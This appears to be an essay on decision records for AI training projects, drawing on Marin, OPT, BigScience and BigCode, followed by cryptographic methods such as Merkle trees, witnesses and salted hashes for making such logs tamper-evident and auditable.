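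The team also changed the run while it was under way. Open Athena had announced that it would, and said the forecast would therefore serve as "a lower bound on performance". This made the forecast easier to meet, because a lower bound isn't wrong if the result is much better than predicted, as a normal forecast would be.

Dial's chart marks five changes, of three kinds:

- **Data.** The team updated the mix of training text and later moved to a second phase with another mix. Training loss changes when the text becomes easier or harder to predict, even if the model is no better. Snowball, for example, trained on more code than the 129B model, which lowered its loss, so Dial warns against comparing the two directly. A fixed benchmark like Paloma solves this problem, but new training data can still push the Paloma score up or down.
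- **Context length.** The team increased the amount of text that the model reads at once from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000, and then to 65,000. Models can usually predict the next token better when they have more of the preceding text, so training loss tends to fall. The effect on Paloma depends partly on the length of the test passages.
- **Software.** The team changed how the chips exchange data. This might sound as if it affects only speed. But the original software gave each expert, or specialised part of the network, a fixed capacity, and Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, reports that it dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. If the replacement dropped fewer, the model may also have learned more from the same text.

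After changes like these, a good result could mean that the scaling law was accurate, or that later improvements made up for an error in it. Nobody will retrain the model without the changes to find out. A team can keep most of its forecast's value by adding a dated revision whenever it changes the run, as with a roadmap. Readers could then see how much the team expected to gain from each change and judge the scaling law separately.

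### Reasons written before and after the result

Dial led the design of the 535B model and published his account of it on 9 November, four days after pretraining ended. He gives three goals: to produce the best possible model by December with the available chips, to show that Marin could train large models predictably, and to provide a base for later post-training. Because of the deadline, the team asked every week whether another week of tuning the software would lead to a better model by December than launching immediately.

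Readers can easily check some of these reasons against earlier records. Dial says the team avoided unfamiliar designs because its two previous mixture-of-experts runs had been very stable. Hall had reported the accuracy of one of those runs in September, so the team had that evidence before it knew how the 535B run would end. Dial also links to GitHub issues about faults that the team found before launch. In one small test, raising a single learning rate by 20% increased the largest gradient spike from six to about 60 times the typical value. The issue describing that test has a lower number than the issue for the 535B run, so it must be older.

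The judgement calls are harder to check. Dial explains that Marin was still approaching the frontier, so a slightly weaker model would be worth much more to it than a failed run. The argument is sensible, but he published it after the cautious approach had worked. In explaining the team's weekly choice, he doesn't say whether anyone wanted to launch earlier or preferred a riskier design. A short decision record each week could have preserved any such disagreements.

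Accounts written at different times can also emphasise different causes. In late September, during the run, Wojdyla explained that better software had made it practical to train a model with 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion. In November, Dial listed six factors that influenced the size, beginning with the deadline. Both explanations can be true, but someone who read only Wojdyla's would think of the size as mainly an engineering achievement.

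For the 32B model, there are two accounts of the same events. Marin created a report on the loss spikes on 25 June 2025, soon after fixing them, and wrote the retrospective later. They agree on the main points, including that the team had been overconfident about doing without QK-Norm, but they differ in some details:

| | Report begun in June | Later retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Why the loss failed to recover from the worst spike | "I dunno why" | A weakness in the model's attention design |
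| How much training the model needed to recover after the fix | About 6.5 billion tokens | About 10 billion tokens |
| The team's own mistakes | Too proud to use QK-Norm | Also accidentally switched off one of the safeguards for a few thousand steps |

The later account is more confident about the cause, perhaps because the fix had worked, and more candid about one mistake, which the team may not have noticed in June. Later explanations can therefore be less flattering, and a project should keep both accounts. The June report was last edited on 7 October, and the dates at the top do not show which sentences the team wrote in June. Marin acknowledges a similar problem with its retrospective on the 8B model, which it wrote after the run and says "may contain minor inaccuracies".

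### Who funds Marin and sets its priorities

Marin has grown from one full-time employee to ten since it joined Open Athena. Hall names the people behind the 535B run and describes what each did, because he thinks long author lists make it hard to tell who did what. For example, Dial led the model design and Will Held prepared much of the data. This is more than most developers disclose, but it doesn't show who had the authority to stop the run. Hall was on holiday and then ill in the weeks before launch, so other people must have made the final decisions.

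The experiment workflow doesn't fill this gap. Contributors label each issue as something to do this week, this quarter or later, but the guidelines don't specify who settles disagreements about those labels. They also don't cover larger questions, such as which model to train next or whether to accept a donation.

Donations have strongly affected Marin's research. Google gave it access to the chips for its 8B and 32B models. Some of the 32B chips were spare capacity that Google could take back at any time, and the team twice changed the amount of text in each training step to suit the chips it had. The 535B run depended on a gift of computing time from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. To use it, the team had to move its whole system from Google's chips to Nvidia's. Dial writes that the speed the team could actually achieve on the hardware influenced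 the design most.

Outsiders can follow the technical consequences of these gifts in detail but learn little about the decisions to accept them. Open Athena's announcement of the Huang gift omits its value, its conditions and whether the project had other offers. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the foundation controls the research. But the gift came from the head of a chip company and led a prominent project to adopt that company's chips. A decision record could show whether anyone discussed the potential conflict of interest.

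Open Athena announced another commitment in the same way in September, when it reported that ARIA, a British government research agency, had chosen it as a partner and that its engineers would work with ARIA's research teams (Open Athena, 2026). The announcement explains the benefits for science, but not what Open Athena's engineers would have less time for or who considered that tradeoff.

Marin's future is also uncertain because it relies on a few donors. Hall says the Huang grant will support its computing over the coming year. *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, an Interconnects commentary prompted partly by a conversation with Liang, argues that only a group of companies can provide stable funding for open models near the frontier. Researchers can't learn from a log of training experiments what Marin will do when the grant ends.

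### Who approves a release?

Marin released the first version of Snowball on 29 October 2026, and its records show in detail how the team chose which version to release. Feuer reports that the team produced more than 100 post-trained models and published a map of how they were related, with the data, code and design decisions for each. Fourteen of them were part of the released model's ancestry. Marin also published its rules for comparing models, so outsiders can check claims such as Feuer's that Snowball is similar in quality to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Snowball's average rank across the tests was 8.13, against 8.93 for gpt-oss (lower is better). The gap would have to exceed 4.14 to be statistically significant, so the results support calling the models similar but not calling Snowball better.

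Snowball was also the first Marin model to which researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford made substantial contributions. For Marin's first two years, outsiders mostly watched and commented, while people at those two institutions did most of the work.

None of this shows who decided that Marin should release a model at all. The experiment workflow ends when the team adds its results to the issue, and has no step for approving a release. The 32B retrospective lists limitations, such as training only on English text and code, but does not mention a safety assessment. The Delphi model card states that the model has had no "safety alignment" and calls it a research artefact. That is a useful warning, but it does not show that anyone assessed what the model could be used for.

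The omission probably did little harm, because the marginal risk of releasing these models was probably small. Marin 32B had a lower average score than Qwen 2.5 32B, which anyone could already download, and Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size. A dated paragraph giving these reasons and the name of the person who approved the release would have been an adequate record.

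The 535B model needs more than a paragraph because it is much larger than Marin's earlier models and its training data included material on coding and on acting as an agent. Marin has also committed itself to open development, so in practice it may decide to release a model when it decides to train it. At that stage it has only a forecast of the model's loss, which is very little evidence of whether the model could help someone write malware. Marin could test the finished model for such abilities before publishing the weights, but the results could affect the release only if someone had the authority to withhold them.

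## What belongs in a decision record, and what does keeping one cost?

Marin's public issues show how an experiment went, but not who could have refused to release the model. A usable decision record has a field for that person, along with eight others:

| Field | What goes in it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | One sentence on what the project will now do | Later disagreement about what people agreed to |
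| Date | The day of the decision and, if different, the day someone wrote it down | Passing off a later explanation as the original one |
| Decider | The person with the authority, and whom they consulted | Responsibility that belongs to "the team" and so to nobody |
| Options rejected | The serious alternatives, including doing nothing | Making a choice look inevitable, or proposing the same idea again a year later |
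| Evidence | The results available on that date | Justifying a choice with results that arrived afterwards |
| Reasons | How the evidence and the project's aims led to the choice | Leaving outsiders to guess at motives, as with Meta's closure of Muse Spark |
| Dissent | The objections, with or without names, and the reply to them | False unanimity |
| Conditions for reopening | An event or date that would trigger a second look | Endless argument, or loyalty to a decision whose basis has gone |
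| Links to results | What happened next, added later with its own date | A log from which nobody learns whether the decisions were good |

The conditions for reopening a decision are probably the most neglected part of the record, because people want to move on once they have decided. When Marin left QK-Norm out of its 32B run, it could have written that it would reconsider after two failed remedies for loss spikes. It might then have avoided some restarts.

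### Where the form comes from

Software developers have kept records like this for years. In a 2011 blog post, the engineer Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record for choices about a program's overall design. He had seen that newcomers puzzled by an old decision could only accept or change it without knowing the reasons for it. Each record is a page or two of text, stored alongside the code, that gives a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. A team that reverses a decision keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard's format has no field for who made the decision or for dissent, which matters little in a small team whose members can ask each other.

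Projects that are open to strangers need fuller decision records. Since 2000, people who want to change the Python programming language have written Python Enhancement Proposals. The author has to seek agreement and document dissenting opinions. An elected council of five, or a delegate it appoints, then accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejected proposals stay in the public index. Because the proposal is written before the decision, readers can see what information the council had when it decided.

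An AI project can take the short format and the rule about superseded records from Nygard, and the fields for dissent, rejected ideas and a named decider from Python. It needs to be stricter about evidence than either, because few labs can afford to repeat a large training run to check one past decision, whereas a software team can often try the alternative.

### Meta's diary of a training run

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3, and published the logbook of its training. According to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, the 114-page logbook covers the on-call engineers who kept the run going from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022.

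Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) summarise in *OPT* what those engineers dealt with. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. At one point it switched to a simpler optimiser, saw progress stall, and switched back. Zhang and colleagues suggest that papers generally omit such details because testing each change separately would take far more compute. That is a good reason to keep a diary, because if nobody will test a change separately, what the engineer wrote that day is the best available evidence of why it was made.

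A diary is hard to search, however. One of the run's leaders said it lasted 56 days, but Lockwood counted 63 calendar days from the first day to the last and had not combed through the logbook to explain the difference. A reader with a harder question, such as why the team chose one restart point over another, has to search the same 114 pages.

The choices that matter most to outsiders also fell largely outside the diary's period, and the paper covers them only in part. Zhang and colleagues dropped several parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, because they made training unstable or "were otherwise deemed unsuitable". The second reason could cover anything from poor quality to legal risk. Meta let anyone download the models with up to 66 billion parameters but gave researchers the largest only on request, under a non-commercial licence. The paper explains this restriction as a way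 to study the model's limitations before wider commercial use. It doesn't explain why the cutoff was 66 billion, who chose it, or whether anyone argued for a different one.

### BigScience's working groups and public notes

BigScience, the workshop that built BLOOM, also recorded much of its work at the time but spread the records over many places. *BigScience* (2022), a case study of the workshop, describes how ten initial proposals grew into 30 working groups. A planning document names each group's chairs and includes a template for proposing new groups. The engineers kept chronicles of the main training runs. A copy of the project's guide on Ecosyste.ms shows that they also published the raw log for an early 13-billion-parameter model, updating it every hour, and summarised their main findings in a "lessons learned" document.

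The project had unusually good reasons for its technical choices. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains how the architecture group worked from a fixed budget. The group compared training texts and design options on models with 1.3 billion parameters, then used scaling laws to choose the size and shape of the final model. It also published its weekly meeting notes.

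But the choices and the reasons for them were in different documents. A public page that BigScience (2022) posted during training lists the results of this work, such as 70 layers and a method called ALiBi for representing word order, without explaining them. Someone who wanted to know why BLOOM used ALiBi had to find the right paper or the right week's notes. A short record for each choice, with links to the relevant paper and notes, would have solved the problem with little extra work, since BigScience had already written everything the record needed.

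Authority was harder still to trace. The planning document lists four chairs for the group on sharing the model and dataset, without ranking them. One was Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer. Linåker and colleagues later learned from interviews that the chief science officer had the final say over BigScience as a whole, and that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. An outsider who relied on the list of chairs would have misjudged who was in charge.

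### BigCode's governance card

BigCode, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow, grew out of BigScience and built models that write computer code. It published a summary of how it worked, Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*. It's far easier to use than a diary or a collection of meeting notes. In a few pages a reader learns that:

- Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the steering committee;
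- a dispute went first to the head of a working group, and to the steering committee only as a last resort;
- the two companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees, and volunteers gave at least as much time again;
- the project spent $39,000 on crowd workers, who marked private information in samples of code so that BigCode could train a tool to remove it.

The card, which Hughes and colleagues call a snapshot, describes the project as it stood in early May 2023, when BigCode released its main model, StarCoder. Most of it therefore covers decisions already made. The online copy that BigCode maintains has a line-by-line edit history, which shows when the wording changed but not when the project made the decisions.

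A summary written afterwards tends to lose changes of plan. BigCode first intended to train a model with 12 billion parameters. By its public announcement in September 2022, the target was 15 billion, and the card gives no reason for the change. At that point BigCode also planned to train on ServiceNow's cluster, but it trained StarCoder on Hugging Face's, and the card doesn't explain that change either. Both changes probably had practical reasons. Two entries in the card's timeline also have the wrong year, which places them months before the project began.

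More seriously, Hughes and colleagues make two statements about attribution that are hard to reconcile. They write that BigCode kept only code whose licence has no attribution clause, because it could not guarantee that a model would credit the original programmers. Elsewhere they tell anyone who downloads the dataset to obey the attribution clauses in the original licences. A record of the licence decision, with a link to the list of accepted licences, would have let readers find out which statement was right. Outsiders could not easily consult the discussions themselves, because BigCode used Slack for all internal communication and people had to apply to join.

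### One decision in the template

BigCode trained StarCoder on The Stack, a dataset of public code from GitHub. BigCode included code without asking its owners but let them withdraw it. The table shows that decision in the template, using information from the governance card.

| Field | What the card provides | State |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Use public code under permissive licences unless the repository's owner opts out | Complete |
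| Date | BigCode launched the opt-out process on 15 November 2022; the date of the decision is missing | Partial |
| Decider | – | **Empty** |
| Options rejected | – | **Empty** |
| Evidence | Interviews and workshops with 50 people, held from January to March 2023, after the launch | Partial |
| Reasons | An open licence usually signals willingness to share, but many programmers chose theirs before code models existed, so they should have a say | Complete |
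| Dissent | Objections from people who opted out; nothing from inside the project | Partial |
| Conditions for reopening | – | **Empty** |
| Links to results | 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data; copies of their code may survive in other people's repositories | Complete |

The most important blank is the one for rejected options. The obvious alternative was to ask permission first, and some of the people who withdrew their code told BigCode that they would have preferred this. BigCode may have considered it and decided that too few programmers would reply, or may never have discussed it. The date of the decision is also missing, so readers can't tell whether the opt-out process was part of the original plan or a response to complaints. BigCode launched the process 19 days after it released The Stack on 27 October 2022.

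Without conditions for reopening the decision, the results are also hard to interpret. Forty-four withdrawals is very few for a dataset of this size, which might mean that programmers were content or that few of them had heard of The Stack. None of the people BigCode interviewed wanted to opt out, but they came from an open-research community and from events about open data and data rights, so they were probably better informed than most programmers and more sympathetic to sharing. BigCode could have set a test in advance, such as asking a random sample of the affected programmers and reconsidering if more than a fifth preferred an opt-in. The number of withdrawals would then have been one piece of evidence among several.

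BigCode recorded individual opt-out requests better than the policy behind them. According to The Turing Way, a handbook on open research, a programmer's request to withdraw code automatically creates a GitHub issue with an author, a date and a status. The record of the decision on StarCoder's licence, which forbids uses such as generating malware, has the same gaps as the record of the opt-out policy. Hughes and colleagues describe the licence's terms, but not who chose it, what alternatives BigCode considered or whether anyone objected.

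### Logs and playbooks in 2025 and 2026

Some small projects publish records of their failures. In November 2026 KE:SAI, a group that works on self-driving vehicles, released a driving model with a log of more than 50 experiments, and *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) stresses that the log includes the ones that failed. The Hugging Face user honglu2875 has published complete logs of 342 language-model training runs in *rig training logs*, with a section about two runs missing from the dataset. Few larger projects are as careful about listing what they left out. Disclosure was easy for both projects, though. KE:SAI's model trains in under a day on eight GPUs, so a rival would gain little from learning about its failures.

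Playbooks are closer to textbooks than to logs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* opens by asking whether the reader needs to train a model at all, and argues that many projects failed because someone decided to build a model that nobody needed. A training log begins after that decision, so it can't reveal the mistake. A decision log should therefore begin with the decision to start the project.

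Probably no large commercial lab today keeps a public log comparable to Meta's, but the evidence is thin. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists at most seven public training logbooks, depending on how one counts BigScience's, and only three of the organisations listed are companies: Meta, Hugging Face and Bloomberg. The list dates from February 2024, and its newest entries are from 2023. Anthropic's roadmap updates are dated and give reasons, but they concern goals rather than the choices made in building a model. Release documents may be getting less detailed at some companies. When the American company Thinking Machines released an open-weight model in 2026, the software developer Simon Willison found its model card much shorter than he had come to expect from US labs, and the accompanying document on training data almost empty. None of this shows that the labs don't write their decisions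 down, since a company can keep excellent internal records and publish very little.

### The objection from cost and delay

Developers can reasonably object that a lab racing its competitors has no time for paperwork, and that a process built on documents and consultation leads to decisions by committee. The usual example is BigScience, which had between 12 and 45 people working on it full-time. An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that running BigScience by committee took a lot of work and time, and that committees are "very inefficient ways to reach consensus". The developer thought that guiding dozens of people requires compromise rather than agreement. The BigScience interviewee partly agreed, and said that BigCode had learned from BigScience's problems by setting more direction at the start and relying less on experimental working groups.

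These are two people's impressions, recalled some years later. Neither said how long the delay was, and nobody knows how quickly a tighter group would have trained a model in dozens of languages with volunteers from 250 organisations. Still, both people know how such projects work, and BigCode's founders, who included BigScience's host, evidently took the criticism seriously. The criticism is about how BigScience reached decisions, though, and the project could have been just as slow without writing anything down.

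At AI Singapore, which is part of a university, most outside contributions need a contract, and a developer interviewed by Linåker and colleagues described "some bureaucracy" in agreeing what each partner would do. Those contracts settle obligations between institutions before work can start, whereas a decision record takes less administration because nobody has to sign it.

Nobody in these projects measured how much work it took to keep records, but BigCode's figures allow a rough estimate. Six full-time employees would have worked about 6,700 hours over the seven months between the project's announcement and StarCoder's release. Writing 30 decision records at two hours each would have taken 60 hours, or less than 1% of that time. The OPT logbook is further evidence that the work is manageable. Meta's engineers wrote nearly two pages a day during constant hardware failures, probably because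 the next person on call needed to know what had happened.

Pausing a training run until a decision record is complete wastes far more resources than writing the record uses. BigCode trained StarCoder's base model on 512 GPUs. Leaving them idle for a week while people commented on a draft would have lost 86,000 GPU-hours, more than a quarter of what the whole run used. Engineers on a live training run should therefore be free to act first and write the record within a day or two, with the dates of both the action and the record.

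Three other limits would reduce the work of keeping a record. The most effective is to record only consequential decisions, and a reasonable test is whether they are hard to reverse, affect people outside the project or use a large part of the budget. The choice of training data and the terms of release would meet this test, but most of OPT's restarts would not, and a line in the diary is enough for them. A developer could still leave out an embarrassing decision by calling it routine. Publishing the test in advance makes that harder, since outsiders can then ask why a particular decision has no entry.

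A lab can also give each decision one named decider. EleutherAI does something similar. When a volunteer proposes a project that the staff have no time for, they may ask that person to run it. BigScience also had a final decider, so naming him in each record would have added no delay. Disagreement can still be painful. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, had the final say on its enhancement proposals until 2018, when he gave up the role after a bitter public argument over a proposal that added a new way to assign values to variables. A lab that publishes its records only after deciding would avoid a public debate beforehand, but it would still face complaints afterwards.

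Finally, a project can record a decision without putting it to a vote. Meta could write down why it set the limit at 66 billion parameters without giving anyone outside the company a say, and a company run by one person could keep a perfect decision log. Keeping a record would still cause some delay, because people who know that their objection will go on record may take longer to phrase it, and a decider may feel obliged to answer it properly. An extra day spent answering an objection is reasonable for a choice such as which data to train on or whether to release the weights, but much harder to justify for the tenth restart of a training run. The choice of what to record therefore affects the delay more than the length of the form does.

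## How can outsiders tell that a decision log is unaltered and complete?

A lab can fill in every field of its decision records and still mislead readers. It can edit an entry after a release goes wrong, backdate an entry, or leave a decision out of the log. A log is auditable if an independent person can check it for these problems, which requires more than publishing it. Cryptography can expose edits and most backdating, but outsiders have to look elsewhere for signs of decisions that nobody recorded.

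### What a Git history proves

Many projects keep their records in Git, software that tracks changes to files. Git gives each saved change, or commit, an identifier computed from its content and the previous commit's identifier. If someone alters an old commit, its identifier and those of all later commits change. Anyone who copied the repository before the alteration would see that the histories no longer match.

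That protection depends on someone else having a copy. The owner can rewrite the history and replace the public version, and a newcomer would see no sign of the change. Git's dates are weak evidence because the person making a commit can set any date. Some important records are also kept outside Git. Marin, for example, holds its discussions in GitHub issues. GitHub shows earlier versions of an edited comment, but a repository's administrators can delete a whole issue.

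### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing the file. Someone who has kept the hash of a long document can therefore check years later that the document is unchanged.

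A lab could hash its whole log as one file, but an auditor would then need every entry, including the confidential ones, to check any of them. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Its best-known use is in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree, which for a log of eight entries looks like this:

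```
                  root
             /            \
        H1234              H5678
        /    \             /    \
     H12      H34       H56      H78
     / \      / \       / \      / \
   H1   H2  H3   H4   H5   H6  H7   H8
```

The log's operator builds it from the bottom:

1. Hash each entry, giving H1 to H8.
2. Join neighbouring hashes and hash each pair, giving H12, H34, H56 and H78.
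3. Do the same again, giving H1234 and H5678.
4. Hash those two together to get the root.

Changing any entry changes the root. The operator also puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

Suppose a lab has published the root, and an auditor holds entry 6, which approves a release. The auditor can check that this entry is in the log, without reading the other seven, if the lab supplies three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The auditor hashes entry 6 to get H6, combines it with H5 to get H56, combines that with H78 to get H5678, and combines that with H1234 to get a root. If the result matches the published root, entry 6 was in the log when the lab computed that root.

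Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof, so a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂(*n*) hashes, rounded up. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Decision logs are far shorter, and the 30 records that a project like BigCode might write would need at most five hashes. A lab would therefore benefit more from being able to prove one entry while keeping the others private than from the tree's efficiency.

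### Proving that a log has only grown

The tree also lets outsiders check that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose an outsider kept the root from when the log had six entries, which was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log now has eight entries, and the lab supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The outsider hashes H1234 with H56 to reproduce the old root, then hashes H56 with H78 and combines H1234 with the result to reproduce the new one. If both match, the first six entries are the same as before and in the same order. If the lab had altered entry 2 in the meantime, it could not find hashes that produced both roots. The supplied hashes are called a consistency proof, and a log of a million entries needs at most 21 of them.

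As with a Git history, the proof is useless if nobody kept the old root. A dishonest lab could also keep two logs, showing a regulator one that records the head of safety's objection to a release and showing the public another that omits it. Each log would be append-only, so both readers' checks would succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and leave the remedy to other work.

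The usual remedy is to appoint witnesses, independent organisations that each keep the latest root they have seen. According to transparency.dev, a site about verifiable logs, a witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with those it signed before. Readers can then require signatures from, say, three of five witnesses. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so the lab could not maintain two conflicting versions of the log unless a witness broke the rules.

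A witness needs only the root, the size of the log and the consistency proof. It doesn't read the entries or judge the decisions, so a university or even a rival lab could do the job cheaply. If witnesses date their signatures, they also make backdating much harder. If an entry is dated January but is missing from the log the witnesses signed at the end of that month, the lab must have added it later, though it may have a good explanation.

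Much of the software already exists. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes newer logs that protect against split views better than Certificate Transparency does. In these logs, the same party writes the entries and runs the log, as an AI lab probably would. The supply of witnesses is less mature. The transparency.dev site lists trial witnesses run by a Google team, which was still preparing its production witness.

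A log that has to last for decades may also still be in use when its hash function is no longer secure. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found better attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The attacks didn't affect systems in use, and HAWK and AES aren't hash functions, but a log should still be able to change algorithms. A lab could rebuild the tree with a new hash function while the old function was still secure, and have an auditor confirm that both trees contained the same entries.

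### Sealing a confidential entry

A lab may have good reasons to keep a decision private for months. It can publish the entry's hash now and the text later, which proves that it hasn't changed the text in between.

A plain hash does not hide a short entry. If the entry answers the question "Will we release the weights?" with only "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The lab therefore adds a salt, a long random string that it generates afresh for each entry and keeps secret:

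sealed entry = SHA-256(salt + "no")

With a 32-byte salt there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, far too many to try. When the lab is ready, it gives the salt and the text to an auditor or the public, who recompute the hash. The lab cannot change its answer to "yes", because it would have to find another salt that, combined with "yes", gave the same hash.

Longer entries may need a salt too, because much of a decision record follows a template and an outsider may already know the date, the decider and the options. The Merkle tree adds another risk. The auditor who checked entry 6 received H5 as part of the proof, so if entry 5 was short and had no salt, the auditor could work out its contents by guessing. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, warns of the same kind of guessing against hashes of users' prompts.

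Anthropic already seals entries on a large scale, though they concern software vulnerabilities rather than its own decisions. Its dashboard had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each begins as a hash of a report on one flaw that Claude found in open-source software. The company reveals the details once the software's maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, and readers can then check them against the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into the hash, which do not include a random salt. This probably matters little here, because each report includes a technical description and a fingerprint of the code that demonstrates the flaw, which would be hard to guess. The same method would be unsafe for a short decision about a release, because outsiders could guess the wording and check it against the hash.

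The ledger also has weaknesses that a decision log should avoid. Its "Date committed" doesn't prove when Anthropic sealed an entry, because the date comes from the company's own records and, as Anthropic states, can be earlier than the date on which it computed or first listed the hash. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, but its description of the ledger includes no Merkle tree or outside witnesses, so readers have to rely on copies that others happen to make. One small copy is *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a public mailing list the day after the launch that recorded the dashboard's opening totals of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in 281 projects. Anyone can use the post to check those totals, but not to check whether an individual hash has changed.

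A lab could also abuse sealed entries by sealing both "yes" and "no" and later opening whichever looked better. Anthropic's ledger keeps the hash of a withdrawn entry, so outsiders can count withdrawals, but they never learn what an entry contained if the company withdrew it before revealing it. In a decision log, an auditor should be able to open every sealed entry, including withdrawn ones. The lab should also deposit the salts with someone else, because an entry whose salt is lost can never be opened.

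### What the proofs leave open

None of these methods can prove that an entry is true. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published SCITT, a general design for logs of signed statements. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues set out the design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. They include "release approvals" among the statements a company might log, but warn that registering a statement proves only who issued it.

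The same limit applies to reasons. If Meta had logged a safety reason for closing Muse Spark in April 2026, the entry would have passed every check even if the real motive was commercial. Logging would still have made a false reason riskier. Meta would have had to choose it before knowing how the decision would turn out, and employees who read the entry could have contradicted it.

A log also can't prove that nobody made decisions elsewhere. Birkholz and colleagues note that an issuer can log only some of its statements. They advise anyone relying on such statements to reject any that lack a receipt from a log they trust. Certificate Transparency uses the same approach. If browsers refuse unlogged certificates, the companies that issue certificates have to log them.

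A site like Hugging Face could apply this to AI by refusing to host weights unless the developer proved it had logged the release decision. That would cover releases through the site, but not decisions to drop a dataset, ignore a test result or withhold a model, because those don't produce a file that anyone could refuse to host.

### How to look for missing entries

Kamimura's draft standard offers a partial answer. It concerns requests that an AI system refuses, and it requires the operator to log each request before the system assesses whether it is safe. The operator must then log exactly one outcome, so that:

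requests = refusals + completed responses + errors

A request without an outcome shows up as a gap. A lab could log release decisions the same way, opening an entry when someone proposes a release and closing it with "released", "withheld" or "postponed". That would make it harder to quietly abandon an awkward question. But Kamimura concedes that the method cannot detect a request nobody logged. Kamimura also knew of no implementation outside the organisation behind the draft.

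Other checks compare the log with evidence that the lab produces for different purposes:

| Check | What it can reveal | How a lab could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Number the entries consecutively | A deleted entry | Never create the entry |
| Require entries at fixed milestones, such as the final choice of data, the start of a large run and the end of safety testing | A milestone that passed without a recorded decision | Write an entry that says almost nothing |
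| Match the log against computing bills | A large training run that isn't in the log | Hide a smaller run among routine experiments |
| Match it against code changes | A new data filter or safety setting with no decision behind it | Work in a private copy of the code |
| Match it against release dates | Weights that came out before anyone approved them | Give early access privately |

Milestones are probably the best place to start checking whether a log is complete, because outsiders can state in advance which entries they expect. A lab can also file an entry saying that it made no major decisions that month. If that is false, its own staff can recognise the lie, whereas a missing entry might be an oversight.

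Checking a decision log against compute records works well for very large runs. Marin's 535B run, at about 80 days on 768 chips, would have used nearly 1.5 million chip-hours, which would be hard to overlook in a cloud provider's bills. The check works less well for smaller projects, since exploratory work can take up most of a training effort. If a lab rents its chips, an auditor can inspect the supplier's bills, but a lab that owns its chips supplies the evidence itself.

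Code changes are easier to check in an open project. An outsider could look for the decision behind each change Marin made during the 535B run and ask about any missing decisions.

Outsiders can find gaps in a log by comparing it with the company's public statements. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about vulnerabilities, did this for Anthropic's ledger about three weeks after the launch, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. The ledger didn't list a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had already announced. It listed 27 fixed flaws, although the company had referred to 88 published advisories, and ten findings had passed the 90-day disclosure deadline without appearing.

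The FreeBSD flaw may have been in the ledger as a sealed hash, which Garrity could not have recognised. By November Anthropic's dashboard listed it openly. Garrity found the discrepancy by knowing about something that should have been in the ledger. Checking hashes would not have revealed it, because every hash could have been correct.

### Model signing and provenance tools

Tools for protecting model files have advanced quickly since early 2025. A developer signs a file with a secret key, which produces a short code that anyone can check against the file and the developer's public identity. The check fails if someone has replaced the weights with a malicious copy.

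*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any size or format. It came from a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. In June, OpenSSF (2025) followed with a specification meant to let different companies' tools work together. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. However, the listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still classes the software as alpha, an early stage of development.

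A signature identifies who published the weights but doesn't show how they made them. Several projects try to extend the evidence back into training:

- Meiklejohn and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose using Sigstore, a public system for signing software, to let developers prove properties of their training data as well as sign their models.
- CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, treats signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about a model's development.
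- *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a tool that generates an inventory of what went into a model, since nobody can guarantee that a hand-written model card is complete or accurate.

An inventory like this could show that a lab used a particular dataset, but not who chose it or what they rejected.

Some newer proposals call for records of "decisions", but the word usually refers to decisions an AI system makes while running. *AIREP* (2026) defines a format for evidence about each of these decisions, and *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would have an independent custodian keep records of what AI agents do. These records could help establish why an agent deleted a customer's files, but not why its developer thought the agent was ready to release.

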